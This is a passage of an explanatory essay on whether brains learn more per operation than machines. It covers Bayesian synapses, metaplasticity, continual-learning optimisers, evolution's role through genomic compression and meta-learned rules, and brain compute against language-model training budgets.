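The full model keeps the mean and variance of the weight's logarithm, so that an excitatory synapse cannot turn into an inhibitory one. It also ignores correlations between synapses. Tracking them all in a neuron with *n* inputs would take about *n*²/2 numbers, or 500,000 for 1,000 inputs, and synapses on different branches would have to share information. But Jegminat, Surace and Pfister (2022), in *Learning as filtering*, included the correlations in a similar model and found that they affect how well it learns.

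### How much the variable rate gains

Aitchison and colleagues first simulated single neurons with three kinds of feedback: a noisy error, an all-or-nothing signal like the one climbing fibres send in the cerebellum, and a reward that gave the size of the error but not its sign. In each case, the Bayesian rule got closer to the target output than a rule with a fixed learning rate, even when they set that rate to its best value.

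This gain is limited, as a short calculation shows. When a target drifts, the weight lags behind it if the learning rate is too low and picks up too much noise if the rate is too high. If a synapse's rate is *c* times its best value, its average squared error is (*c* + 1/*c*)/2 times the minimum. In the simulations, 95% of inputs fired between 0.1 and 10 times a second, so by the square-root rule, the best learning rates at the two extremes differ by a factor of at most ten. A compromise rate would be off by a factor of about 3.2 at each extreme, which raises the error there by only 74%.

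The gain was much larger in a recurrent network that learned to produce a target pattern over time. The Bayesian rule and the fixed-rate rule improved equally quickly at first, but after 500 to 1,000 training trials, the Bayesian rule's squared error was about a tenth of the lowest that any fixed rate achieved.

This comparison favors the Bayesian rule. The targets did not drift in this simulation, so the Bayesian rule's learning rates fell steadily during training, while the other rule's rate stayed constant. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training too, and a rule with one shared but falling rate might have closed much of the gap. The network also learned only the weights into its output, where the error is directly available, so the result does not show that variable rates help when errors have to travel through several layers.

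### Do real synapses behave this way?

The same synapse can produce a large voltage change after one spike and a small one after the next. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that this variability is useful because it conveys to the rest of the brain how uncertain the weight is. An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Synapses* (Aitchison, Pouget and Latham, 2014), gives the example of a person deciding whether to jump over a puddle. They need a best guess about where they will land and an estimate of how far off it might be. If every synapse varies in proportion to its uncertainty, the brain's prediction of the landing spot will also vary in proportion to its uncertainty.

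This hypothesis is separate from the learning rule, but it makes the rule easier to test. If a synapse's responses have mean μ and variance σ², then the variance divided by the mean should be inversely proportional to the square root of the input's firing rate. Plotted on logarithmic axes, this relationship is a line with a slope of −0.5.

Aitchison and colleagues checked this with existing data from the visual cortex of mice. Ko and colleagues had measured the neurons' activity in living animals and then recorded from connected pairs outside the body. Across 136 data points, the slope was −0.62, which is clearly different from zero and consistent with −0.5. The 2014 version estimated the firing rates from the same recordings in another way and found a slope of −1.05, which was also statistically consistent with −0.5. The data can show that variability falls as firing rate rises, but they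 are too noisy to be much of a test of the predicted square root.

Energy efficiency could also explain this pattern. Reliable transmission takes energy, so an efficient neuron would make a synapse reliable only where variability does the most harm. According to *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, this idea predicts the same fall in variability with firing rate and the same slower learning at less variable synapses. Measuring learning rates directly would therefore not distinguish the two theories, but it would show whether synapses adjust their rates at all, which is what matters for learning per operation. Aitchison and colleagues say that such an experiment would have to track synapses for long periods, preferably in living animals, and that nobody has done it yet.

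### Protecting old memories

The Bayesian rule is one form of *metaplasticity*, a change in how readily a synapse changes. Neuroscientists have also studied metaplasticity as a way to store new memories without overwriting old ones. This is difficult because synapses that change easily lose old memories, while those that resist change hardly record new ones.

The simplest model has *N* synapses that are each either weak or strong. Every memory asks each synapse to be in one of the two states, chosen at random, and the synapse complies with probability *q*. After *t* more memories, the strength of the original memory relative to the noise from all the others is

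$$\sqrt N\,q\,(1-q)^t .$$

The network has lost the memory once this falls below 1. With a million synapses and *q* = 0.5, a new memory starts very strong, at 500, but lasts for only about nine more memories. Memories last longest when *q* is about 0.003. They then last for about 370 more memories but start at only 2.7, barely above the noise. *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) summarises the general result that lifetime grows with the logarithm of *N* for highly plastic synapses and with √*N* for rigid ones.

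In 2005, Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed the *cascade model*, in which a synapse is still either weak or strong but also has a series of hidden levels. A synapse at the top level switches easily. If it keeps receiving signals to stay as it is, it moves down to levels where it is harder to switch. Some synapses can therefore readily record new memories while others preserve old ones. Both the initial strength and the lifetime of a memory then grow with √*N*, so a memory no longer has to start weak to last long.

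Benna and Fusi improved on this with a synapse that works like a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to that beaker and weakening it removes some, and the change then spreads slowly along the row. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so each beaker takes about four times as long to respond. Ten beakers can therefore cover timescales that differ by a factor of 4⁹, or about 260,000.

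Liquid also flows back, so if many events have strengthened a synapse and filled the later beakers, a single weakening soon fades as those beakers refill the first one. The model also explains why spaced practice works better than cramming, because the pauses give the liquid time to reach the larger beakers.

The sizes of the beakers and tubes make a memory fade in proportion to 1/√*t*. A slower decay would be no use, because the leftovers of old memories would add up without limit. With a 1/√*t* decay, the combined variance of *T* old memories is the sum of 1/*t*, which is about ln *T*. The strength of a memory relative to the noise is then roughly √(*N*/(*t* ln *T*)), and it reaches 1 when

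$$T \ln T \approx N .$$

For a million synapses, this gives a lifetime of about 88,000 memories, ignoring constant factors, compared with 370 for the best simple synapse. Having a hundred times as many synapses would make memories last about 70 times as long with the chained kind, compared with ten times as long with the simple kind.

| Type of synapse | Initial strength of a memory | Lifetime of a memory |
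|---|---|---|
| Simple, highly plastic | √*N* | log *N* |
| Simple, rigid | about 1 | √*N* |
| Cascade | √*N* | √*N* |
| Chained variables | about √*N* | almost *N* |

These results assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. Benna and Fusi found the same growth in simple circuits that have to retrieve the memories themselves. The model still works when each beaker has only a limited number of levels, as it would in a synapse with a few dozen molecules of a key enzyme.

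Storing more is not the same as learning more per operation. The models take the desired change to each synapse as given, so they do not address credit assignment. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, also notes that complex synapses matter when changes have limited precision, as they do in biology. Computers can store weights much more precisely, and they can keep and reuse their training data. Complex synapses may therefore overcome a limitation that machines mostly don't have. They would also take more computation to simulate than simple ones.

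### Metaplasticity in machines

Machines have the same handicap when they learn tasks in sequence without returning to old data. Training on the second task overwrites what the network learned from the first, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

*Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. After task A, the training program estimates the importance $F_i$ of each weight from the squares of its gradients. It then learns task B by minimising

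$$E_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^A)^2$$

where $w_i^A$ is the weight's value after task A and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose task A left a weight at 0, and task B alone would move it to 1, with a curvature of 1. If $\lambda F_i$ is 9, the weight moves only to 0.1. If $\lambda F_i$ is 0.1, it moves to 0.91. As *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* points out, the method needs a signal that the task has changed and a separate phase for consolidation. A brain rarely gets such a clear signal.

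Laborieux and colleagues avoided this requirement in 2021 with *metaplastic binary networks*. Each weight is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of a hidden number *h* that the training program keeps. When an update would push *h* toward zero, the program multiplies the update by 1 − tanh²(*mh*), where *m* is a constant. With *m* = 1, the update has 79% of its normal effect if *h* is 0.5, but only 7% if *h* is 2. A weight whose hidden number has moved far from zero is therefore hard to flip, much like a synapse deep in the cascade.

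The closest machine version of the Bayesian synapse is MESU, short for "metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty". Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, gave each weight a mean and a variance and derived the rule

$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial\mu} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}\,(\mu_{\text{prior}}-\mu)$$

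where *C* is the error averaged over random weights drawn from this distribution, and *N* is now the number of recent batches the network should remember. The second term makes it gradually forget anything older. This is nearly the rule of Aitchison and colleagues, with a gradient from backpropagation in place of the neuron's feedback.

Forgetting is essential here. If *h* is the average curvature for a weight, the rule for the variance settles at

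$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = N h + \frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}}.$$

With a memory of 1,000 batches, a curvature of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, the variance of an important weight settles at about 0.01, while that of a weight that doesn't affect the error stays at 1. The important weight learns a hundred times more slowly but never stops learning. Without forgetting, its variance would keep falling, to about 0.00001 after a million batches, and the weight could hardly learn anything new. Bonnet and colleagues call this *catastrophic remembering*, the opposite of catastrophic forgetting.

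MESU trained on 200 tasks in sequence, each of which scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits in a different fixed order. It beat established consolidation methods on final accuracy, on learning the later tasks and on recognising unfamiliar images. It also did better than conventional training when the categories of CIFAR-100 arrived in groups. The scrambled digits are a good test of whether a method protects old knowledge from being overwritten. They don't test well whether that knowledge helps with new tasks, because each new order breaks up the shapes the network has learned to recognise.

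MESU's extra computation comes mainly from drawing random weights, since each additional draw needs another forward and backward pass. With ten draws per batch, training would take about ten times as much computation as ordinary backpropagation. *Bayesian Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty* (2023), an earlier paper on MESU, suggests that devices such as memristors could reduce this computation. In a brain, the natural variability of synapses might supply the random draws.

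### How much is left after Adam?

A fair comparison with machines should use Adam or a similar optimiser rather than plain SGD, because that is how engineers usually train large language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. In the example with weights *a* and *b*, SGD's first step moves *a* ten times as far as *b*, while Adam's moves both equally far. The ideal step would move *b* ten times as far as *a*, so Adam partly corrects SGD's error.

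Adam also gives rarely used weights larger steps, much as the Bayesian synapse does. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 on 1% of training steps and zero on the rest. Its average squared gradient is 0.01, with a square root of 0.1, so when the gradient is 1, Adam moves the weight about ten times as far as one whose gradient is always 1. Aitchison and colleagues predicted the same square-root relationship for synapses, and they note that their Bayesian principle can also reproduce leading adaptive optimisers.

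*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a fuller Bayesian treatment adds anything by comparing AdamW, a common version of Adam, with an optimiser called IVON. Like MESU, IVON keeps a mean and a variance for each weight and takes larger steps where the variance is high. It usually needs only one random draw per update, because it can estimate the curvature from the gradient with almost no extra computation. For example, if the error is ½*hw*², where *h* is the curvature, and the weight is μ + σε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient is *h*(μ + σε). Multiplying this by ε/σ and averaging over the noise gives exactly *h*. IVON therefore needs nearly the same amount of computation as AdamW.

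Shen and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from scratch with each optimiser. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Weights in the model | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

IVON beat AdamW at every size, but not by much. With AdamW, going from 355 to 773 million weights cut perplexity from 14.5 to 13.0. If perplexity kept falling at the same rate with the logarithm of model size, and each model trained on the same amount of text, AdamW would need a model about 25% larger, and about 25% more computation, to match IVON's 12.6. This is a rough estimate from one family of models, but a 25% difference is tiny beside the factors of a thousand that forecasters consider for *k*.

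Image recognition gave a more mixed picture. The table shows percentage accuracy, with IVON using the mean of each weight.

| Network and dataset | SGD | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.6 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 61.4 | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 64.1 | 74.5 |

Plain SGD beat AdamW on all three tasks, so giving each weight its own step size does not always help. Shen and colleagues think AdamW overfitted the smaller datasets. IVON's lead over SGD was at most one percentage point. Averaging the predictions of 64 random draws raised its accuracy by another 0.2 to 0.6 points and made its confidence more accurate, but each prediction then took 64 forward passes.

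These tests used shuffled data and many repetitions, which suit machines. The continual-learning results suggest that separate learning rates may help more when an animal meets each situation only once. Machines could also use separate rates in that setting, so the brain would keep its advantage only until engineers copied the method.

### What better steps cannot fix

MESU and IVON get their gradients from backpropagation. Aitchison and colleagues likewise assume that each neuron receives a useful feedback signal, and say its source is a separate question. A learning rate is always positive, so it can make a weight's change larger or smaller but cannot reverse it. If a rule sends a neuron a signal with the wrong sign, as e-prop can when it leaves out effects through other neurons, a well-chosen rate can only make the wrong change smaller.

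The Bayesian rule may even make a consistent error harder to correct. In the simplest version, the variance shrinks whenever the input fires, whatever the feedback. Suppose the feedback is always too high by 2 and the synapse is the neuron's only active input. Its weight will settle 2 above the target, and its variance will fall as much as it would with correct feedback. If the feedback later improves, the synapse will respond slowly because its learning rate is already low.

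Random noise does less harm because the rule averages it out efficiently, but averaging cannot supply information that the feedback lacks. In the 2014 simulations, Aitchison and colleagues gave each neuron 1,000 inputs when it learned from an error but only 100 when it learned from reward, because learning from reward was much harder. A brain that learned from a single broadcast reward would still face most of the slowdown calculated in the second section, however well its synapses adjusted their steps.

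## Can evolution compensate for a weaker learning rule?

Evolution can partly compensate for a weak learning rule, because an animal born with useful wiring has less to learn. In simulations, some networks with inherited structure performed well before any training, and others learned a task in a tenth of the usual time. But the human genome is far too small to store what an adult knows, so inheritance is a much better explanation for how a foal walks than for how a person learns chemistry.

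### Zador's argument for innate ability

Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from wiring encoded in the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and colts walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In such cases, the animal has too little experience for any learning rule to produce the behaviour.

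Natural selection favours this kind of head start. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and an otherwise equal species starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will win because more of its young survive the month. Learning is worth the delay when the environment varies too much for genes to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

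If Zador is right, an animal could be highly capable with a mediocre learning rule. His argument is weakest for people, who he acknowledges spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Forecasts about advanced AI mostly concern abilities such as programming and science, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for in any detail.

### How much wiring fits in a genome?

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it can carry 2 bits. Spread over the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, this comes to

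$$\frac{3.1\times10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bits}}{10^{14}\ \text{synapses}} \approx 6\times10^{-5}\ \text{bits per synapse},$$

or one bit for every 16,000 synapses, even if the genome did nothing but describe the brain. Zador calculates that naming the target of a single connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it would still leave out how strong each connection is.

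The limit doesn't apply to very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which neurons connect to which needs only about 91,000 bits. Its genome could hold that table about 2,000 times over.

The genome of an animal with a large brain has to contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. A very short rule can describe a huge network, as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" does for a grid of any size. Zador also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This instruction is short too, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computation. The size of the genome therefore limits how much detail evolution can pass on, but not how capable the brain can become through learning.

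### Squeezing a network through a genomic bottleneck

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much ability could survive this compression. They gave each neuron in a network a label made of ones and zeros. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons and produced the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced all the large network's weights.

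Shuvaev and colleagues trained the two networks by repeating a cycle 500 times. In each cycle, they trained the large network on its task for a while, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights, then replaced the large network's weights with these reproductions. The genomic network was too small to memorise the weights, so it had to encode regularities in them. For instance, the labels of input neurons gave their positions in the image, which made it easy to encode weights that changed smoothly from one pixel to the next.

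The table compares the accuracy of newly generated networks with that of ordinary networks after full training. Random guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

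In the video game BeamRider, the network kept nearly all its skill when compressed about 3,500-fold. But training had only doubled the score in that game, so there was less skill to preserve.

These ratios are far below 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the minimum size of the genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could in principle be compressed much more. But that minimum is only enough to tell the neurons apart. The size needed to perform well also depends on the task, and at similar compression the CIFAR-10 network lost far more accuracy than the MNIST one.

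The compressed CIFAR-10 networks started with higher accuracy but did not learn any faster from there. Their learning curves matched the later part of an ordinary network's curve. This kind of inheritance lets a network skip the early stage of learning, when accuracy usually rises quickly, but it still relies on the learning rule for the slower stage.

Compression sometimes helped with a new task. Shuvaev and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, then passed only the first layer to a network learning to read house numbers. That network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data if the layer came from the genomic network, compared with 4.8 if they copied the layer directly. A simulated cheetah with compressed weights also adapted faster than one with directly copied weights when gravity increased by 50%. But a network that inherited weights for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing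 more slowly than one that started from random weights.

In this method, each generation passes on what it learned during its life, and gradients train both networks, so it is not a realistic model of evolution. The results show that a short genome can encode useful weights, but not that mutation and selection would find that genome. Learning within each life also used backpropagation, so the experiments did not test whether good initial weights can make up for a weak learning rule.

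### Selecting for the ability to learn

In *evolutionary conditioning*, a 2026 procedure, each network in a generation trains briefly with backpropagation, and the networks that perform best afterwards become parents. Their offspring inherit the parents' weights from *before* training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favors networks for how well they can learn rather than how well they perform before training.

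On their own, the conditioned networks were no better than untrained ones. After 2,000 generations of selection on a pole-balancing task, they kept the pole up for an average of 5 time steps, compared with 7 for untrained networks. Ordinary gradient training and a standard evolutionary algorithm both reached the maximum of 1,000 time steps.

Evolution can give a network a large advantage that appears only once it starts learning. In a second task, associating plants and animals with their attributes, a new network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set level of error. After 4,000 generations of conditioning, a network needed only 148, although its error before training had not improved.

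The networks may have inherited hidden knowledge of the task rather than a general talent for learning, because they learned the same task on which their ancestors had been selected. They also inherited every weight directly, which the arithmetic above rules out for a human brain.

### Wiring that works with untrained weights

Evolution could avoid the problem of storing weights by finding wiring that works with almost any weights. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for such wiring. They started with sparse networks that had no hidden neurons. They tested each network several times, using one weight for all its connections and changing that weight between tests. Networks that performed well across the tests and had few connections produced the next generation. Each new network differed from its parent by an extra neuron, an extra connection or a change in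 how one neuron responded to its input.

One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it balanced. The table gives average scores for the best evolved network and for a standard network.

| Weights | Evolved wiring | Standard wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random weight for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random weight shared by all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best single shared weight | 723 | 8 |
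| Separately trained weights | 932 | 918 |

A learner that could adjust only one number would come close to a good score with evolved wiring but make no progress with standard wiring. On MNIST, an evolved network averaged 82% accuracy when all its connections shared one random weight. With the best shared weight it reached 92%, about the same as a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights.

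The first row of the table is the most relevant to brains, because real synapses do not all have the same strength. Gaier and Ha found that their networks depended on consistent weights, and especially on consistent signs. A brain could meet part of this requirement if evolution fixed which cells excite and which inhibit. Evolution could also adjust the neurons themselves. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network whose connections kept separate random weights while a search adjusted 396 numbers that controlled how its neurons behaved. The most successful run scored 892 on the pole task.

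Large random networks may also contain useful smaller ones. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and learns which connections to keep. However, the method chooses these connections by passing gradients backward, so it still needs a good credit signal.

Wiring can also change which learning rule works best. When Gaier and Ha trained the individual weights of their evolved MNIST networks, methods that use only the network's score did better than backpropagation. They suspect that the unusual mixture of neuron responses made the error surface hard for gradients to follow. The trained network reached only 94.2% accuracy, while a small convolutional network trained in the usual way reaches 99.3%. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) goes further by evolving wiring to suit a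 fixed three-factor rule with a single global reward. It claims state-of-the-art results in continuous control, based on its own comparisons.

### Evolving the learning rule

Evolution could also improve the learning rule itself. A rule needs very little space in a genome because every synapse of the same type can use it. Researchers imitate the evolution of learning rules with *meta-learning*, in which an outer search adjusts a rule and an inner loop tests each version by training new networks with it.

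Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2022), in *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*, used this approach to improve feedback alignment. Their five-layer networks started from random weights and saw 250 images, one at a time. With feedback alignment they reached about 25% accuracy, and with backpropagation about 70%. The outer search then combined ten candidate terms and penalised rules that used many of them. Three terms survived:

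$$\Delta W_\ell = a\,\delta_\ell h_{\ell-1}^T + b\,\delta_\ell\delta_{\ell-1}^T + c\left(h_\ell h_{\ell-1}^T - h_\ell h_\ell^T W_\ell\right)$$

where *h* stands for activities, δ for error signals, and the search sets *a*, *b* and *c*. With about 300 rounds of search, accuracy came close to backpropagation's.

The first term is ordinary feedback alignment. The second multiplies the errors of the two neurons that a synapse joins. The lower neuron's error arrives through the random feedback connections, so this product carries information about those connections and pushes the forward weights to match them. In a three-layer test, the second term reduced the misalignment of the error signals from 82° to 28° in the upper hidden layer and from 77° to 50° in the lower one. By the cos²θ rule, guaranteed progress in the upper layer rises from 2% to 78% of normal.

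The third term is Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule that keeps weights from growing without limit. It barely changed the angles but improved accuracy, because it made the neurons in a layer respond to different features. A learning rule can therefore improve without following the gradient more closely.

This is the most direct evidence that evolution could turn a weak rule into a much stronger one. But the experiment measured only the start of learning, and a rule that does well on 250 images may still fall behind over millions. The search also used gradients to improve the rule, and Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum chose the ten candidate terms themselves.

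Searches with fewer hints have had more modest results. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, automatically generated candidate terms by multiplying up to four local quantities, such as weights and activities. They built a separate objective from these terms for each layer of a three-layer network. The network had to recognise digits from a single row of 28 pixels, and they tested the rules on digits they had not used in the search.

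The best-known version let each layer use information from itself and the next layer. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation, and learned more slowly. Leaving the first layer at its random starting weights and training the rest gave 63%, so the discovered rule did improve the first layer. But setting that layer to the main patterns of variation in the data, which a simple Hebbian rule known for decades can find, gave 68%, slightly more than the discovered rule.

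### Did evolution supply knowledge or a way of learning?

Byrnes, whose criticism of the lifetime anchor appears in the first section, agrees that evolution matters but disagrees about what it contributed. He thinks the cortex and cerebellum learn largely *from scratch*, starting with little useful knowledge in their connections. In his view, evolution supplied the learning algorithm, the overall architecture, the reward signals, and settings such as learning rates that change with age and alertness. He doesn't extend the from-scratch claim to older structures such as the brainstem and hypothalamus, which could account for many of the instincts Zador describes.

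One possible objection is that the brain starts training before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and simulations suggest that they can help organise the visual cortex. Evolution could therefore provide practice data instead of finished connections. Some researchers think this data could be better than real images, because the waves change as the brain develops and because input may have a lasting effect while the cortex is most adaptable.

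Byrnes replies that retinal waves carry far less information than an adult brain contains, and may save only a few days of learning. Newborns cannot speak or reason about abstract concepts, so they must learn to do so mostly from real experience. A direct test would have to replace the waves with natural images during development, which is very hard to do. He is more open to the idea that evolution controls the order of learning, and cites simulations by O'Reilly in which a model of the visual cortex failed to learn unless the pathway for locating objects developed before the one for identifying them.

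We can't choose between these views based on the size of the genome, because a few billion bits could hold many instincts, a good learning algorithm or both. Anatomy gives Byrnes some support. Zador himself notes that the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have similar wiring, which would make sense if evolution had produced one general method and reused it. Byrnes's account is also more convincing for skills such as reading and mathematics, which evolution had no time to build in.

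Whether evolution mostly supplied knowledge or the means of learning matters for *k*, the ratio of the brain's learning per operation to the machine's. If it mostly supplied knowledge, people's abilities are weak evidence of how good their learning rule is. If it mostly supplied the means of learning, then either the rule is good or the architecture and training schedule make up for its faults. Once engineers know what that architecture and schedule are, they can copy them more easily than a billion years of accumulated instincts.

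### Who pays for evolution's search?

All of these inherited advantages took computation to find. In the evolutionary conditioning experiment, 100 networks trained for 100 passes each in every one of 4,000 generations, a total of 40 million passes. Each later network saved about 1,450 passes, so about 28,000 networks would have to use the result before the search saved as many passes as it took.

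Gaier and Ha's search on MNIST had 960 networks in each of 4,096 generations. If it tested each network with six weight values on 1,000 images, it needed about 24 billion forward passes. Training a linear classifier to the same accuracy, by going through MNIST's 60,000 training images 20 times, takes the equivalent of fewer than 4 million forward passes.

For the human brain, the numbers are far larger. The median for Cotra's evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ for the raw lifetime anchor. Counting all of evolution's computation toward one person's learning would make the brain's learning per operation 10¹⁷ times lower. It is fairer to divide the total among everyone who has benefited. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so each person's share would be 10³⁰ FLOP, still a million times the lifetime figure. Even that share is too high, because other species also benefited and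 selection was also shaping the rest of animals' bodies. But it would have to be a million times too high for the true share to be comparable to the lifetime figure.

Designing machines takes computation too. Suppose 10,000 researchers spent 2,000 hours a year for ten years developing today's architectures and optimisers. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, their brains would have performed about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP during working hours, 700 times the raw lifetime anchor. The computation used in failed experiments would add to this total.

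Engineers sometimes use automated search as well. In *VeLO*, Metz and Harrison (2022) trained a neural network to act as an optimiser, using a wide range of learning problems. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). If each chip performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total was about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the raw lifetime anchor.

According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), VeLO's developers claimed that it trained networks at least four times as fast as tuned Adam on half of their test problems. If it were exactly four times as fast, it would save as much compute as its search used after replacing about 5,300 TPU-months of ordinary training. But it must be given the number of training steps in advance.

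Whether to count the design work done by evolution and by engineers depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that already has a good design only needs to do the training run, so a forecast of that run should leave out past design work by either. If the company still needs to find something that evolution found, the forecast has to include the work of finding it. The search could take far less work than evolution's did, because engineers can use gradients and can reason about why a design failed.

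Even if we ignore the work that went into designing brains and networks, comparing them doesn't isolate the learning rule, because a brain starts with inherited structure and a new network usually starts with random weights. In the evolutionary conditioning experiment, the conditioned network learned eleven times as fast as the new one, although both used backpropagation. Someone who saw only the two training times might wrongly conclude that the faster network had a better learning rule.

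## What do the total budgets of brains and trained models show?

A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while they grow up, by the central estimate. The largest language models now take hundreds of times as much computation to train, yet people still learn some things far better than the models do. This comparison is poor evidence about learning rules, because brains and models also differ in their data, objectives, size and what they end up knowing. It matters more for forecasts, because AI developers already have enough computation to train a machine that learns as much per operation as a person does, unless the estimate for the brain is much too low.

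### What learning may cost a brain

The brain uses part of its computation to change synapses rather than send signals through them. Nobody knows how large that part is, because the brain's learning rule is unknown. Carlsmith therefore collected rough figures for several known rules, along with experts' opinions of them. In the table, a "static" network has weights that don't change.

| Learning rule | Computation | Expert opinion |
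|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | 3 to 5 FLOP per synaptic update | Zador expected the general outline to be correct |
| Benna and Fusi's chained synapses | Perhaps 2 to 30 times a network with one number per synapse | Some theorists consider synapses of this kind necessary |
| Gradient methods such as backpropagation | About 2 times a static network | Kording, Pearlmutter and Richards favoured this range |
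| Methods that also use curvature | Very large, and grows steeply with network size | Christiano thought it very implausible that brains do this |
| Node perturbation | Less than 2 times a static network | Richards thought people learn from less data than it would need |

The factor of two for gradient methods is a little lower than the second section's three, but the other uncertainties are much larger. The range for chained synapses is especially uncertain. In 2018, Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables to every synapse in a simulated network, yet their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Node perturbation appears to need little computation only because the table leaves out how many updates it needs.

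Carlsmith's best guess is that learning takes between 1 and 100 FLOP each time a spike passes through a synapse, the same range he allows for transmitting the spike. If 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses every second, learning takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. His central estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵, so learning could account for a small part of the total or raise it tenfold.

Two kinds of indirect evidence make him doubt that the figure is higher. First, many of the physical changes involved in learning are slow. Zuo and colleagues found that over two weeks, adult mice lost and grew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. Second, the brain has limited energy for learning. Lennie estimated in 2003 that ordinary signalling takes 54% of the neocortex's energy and maintaining the supporting cells another 10%, which leaves 36% for learning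 and everything else. But a process that uses little energy can still take many operations to simulate, so energy use is only a rough guide.

Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate. He relied mainly on experts' comments and warns that the brain may learn in a way unlike any known rule. Kording suggested to him that brains might also adjust ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage. These channels far outnumber synapses. Synapses might also have to compute continuously, not only when a spike arrives. Even one FLOP per synapse per millisecond would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, raising the lifetime total to at least 10²⁶.

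### How much computation models use

The table compares four language models with the raw lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 are estimates listed in Matuschak's *GPT-4* (2023). Meta published the total for Llama 3.1, and Epoch AI estimated the total for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Year | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
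| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The top of Carlsmith's range for a brain's lifetime total is 10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took five times as much. Most developers of newer models do not publish how much computation they used.

Llama 3.1 is the easiest to compare with a brain, because Meta also published its size and the amount of text it trained on. It has 405 billion weights and read 15.6 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes three multiplications and three additions per weight for each token, so the total is

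$$6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}\ \text{weights}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The brain has about 250 times as many connections as Llama, but training used each of Llama's weights about 1.6 × 10¹³ times, which is about 16,000 times the 10⁹ or so signals each synapse carries while a person grows up. Two learners with such different designs could have similar totals for reasons unrelated to their learning rules.

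### Human experience and training data

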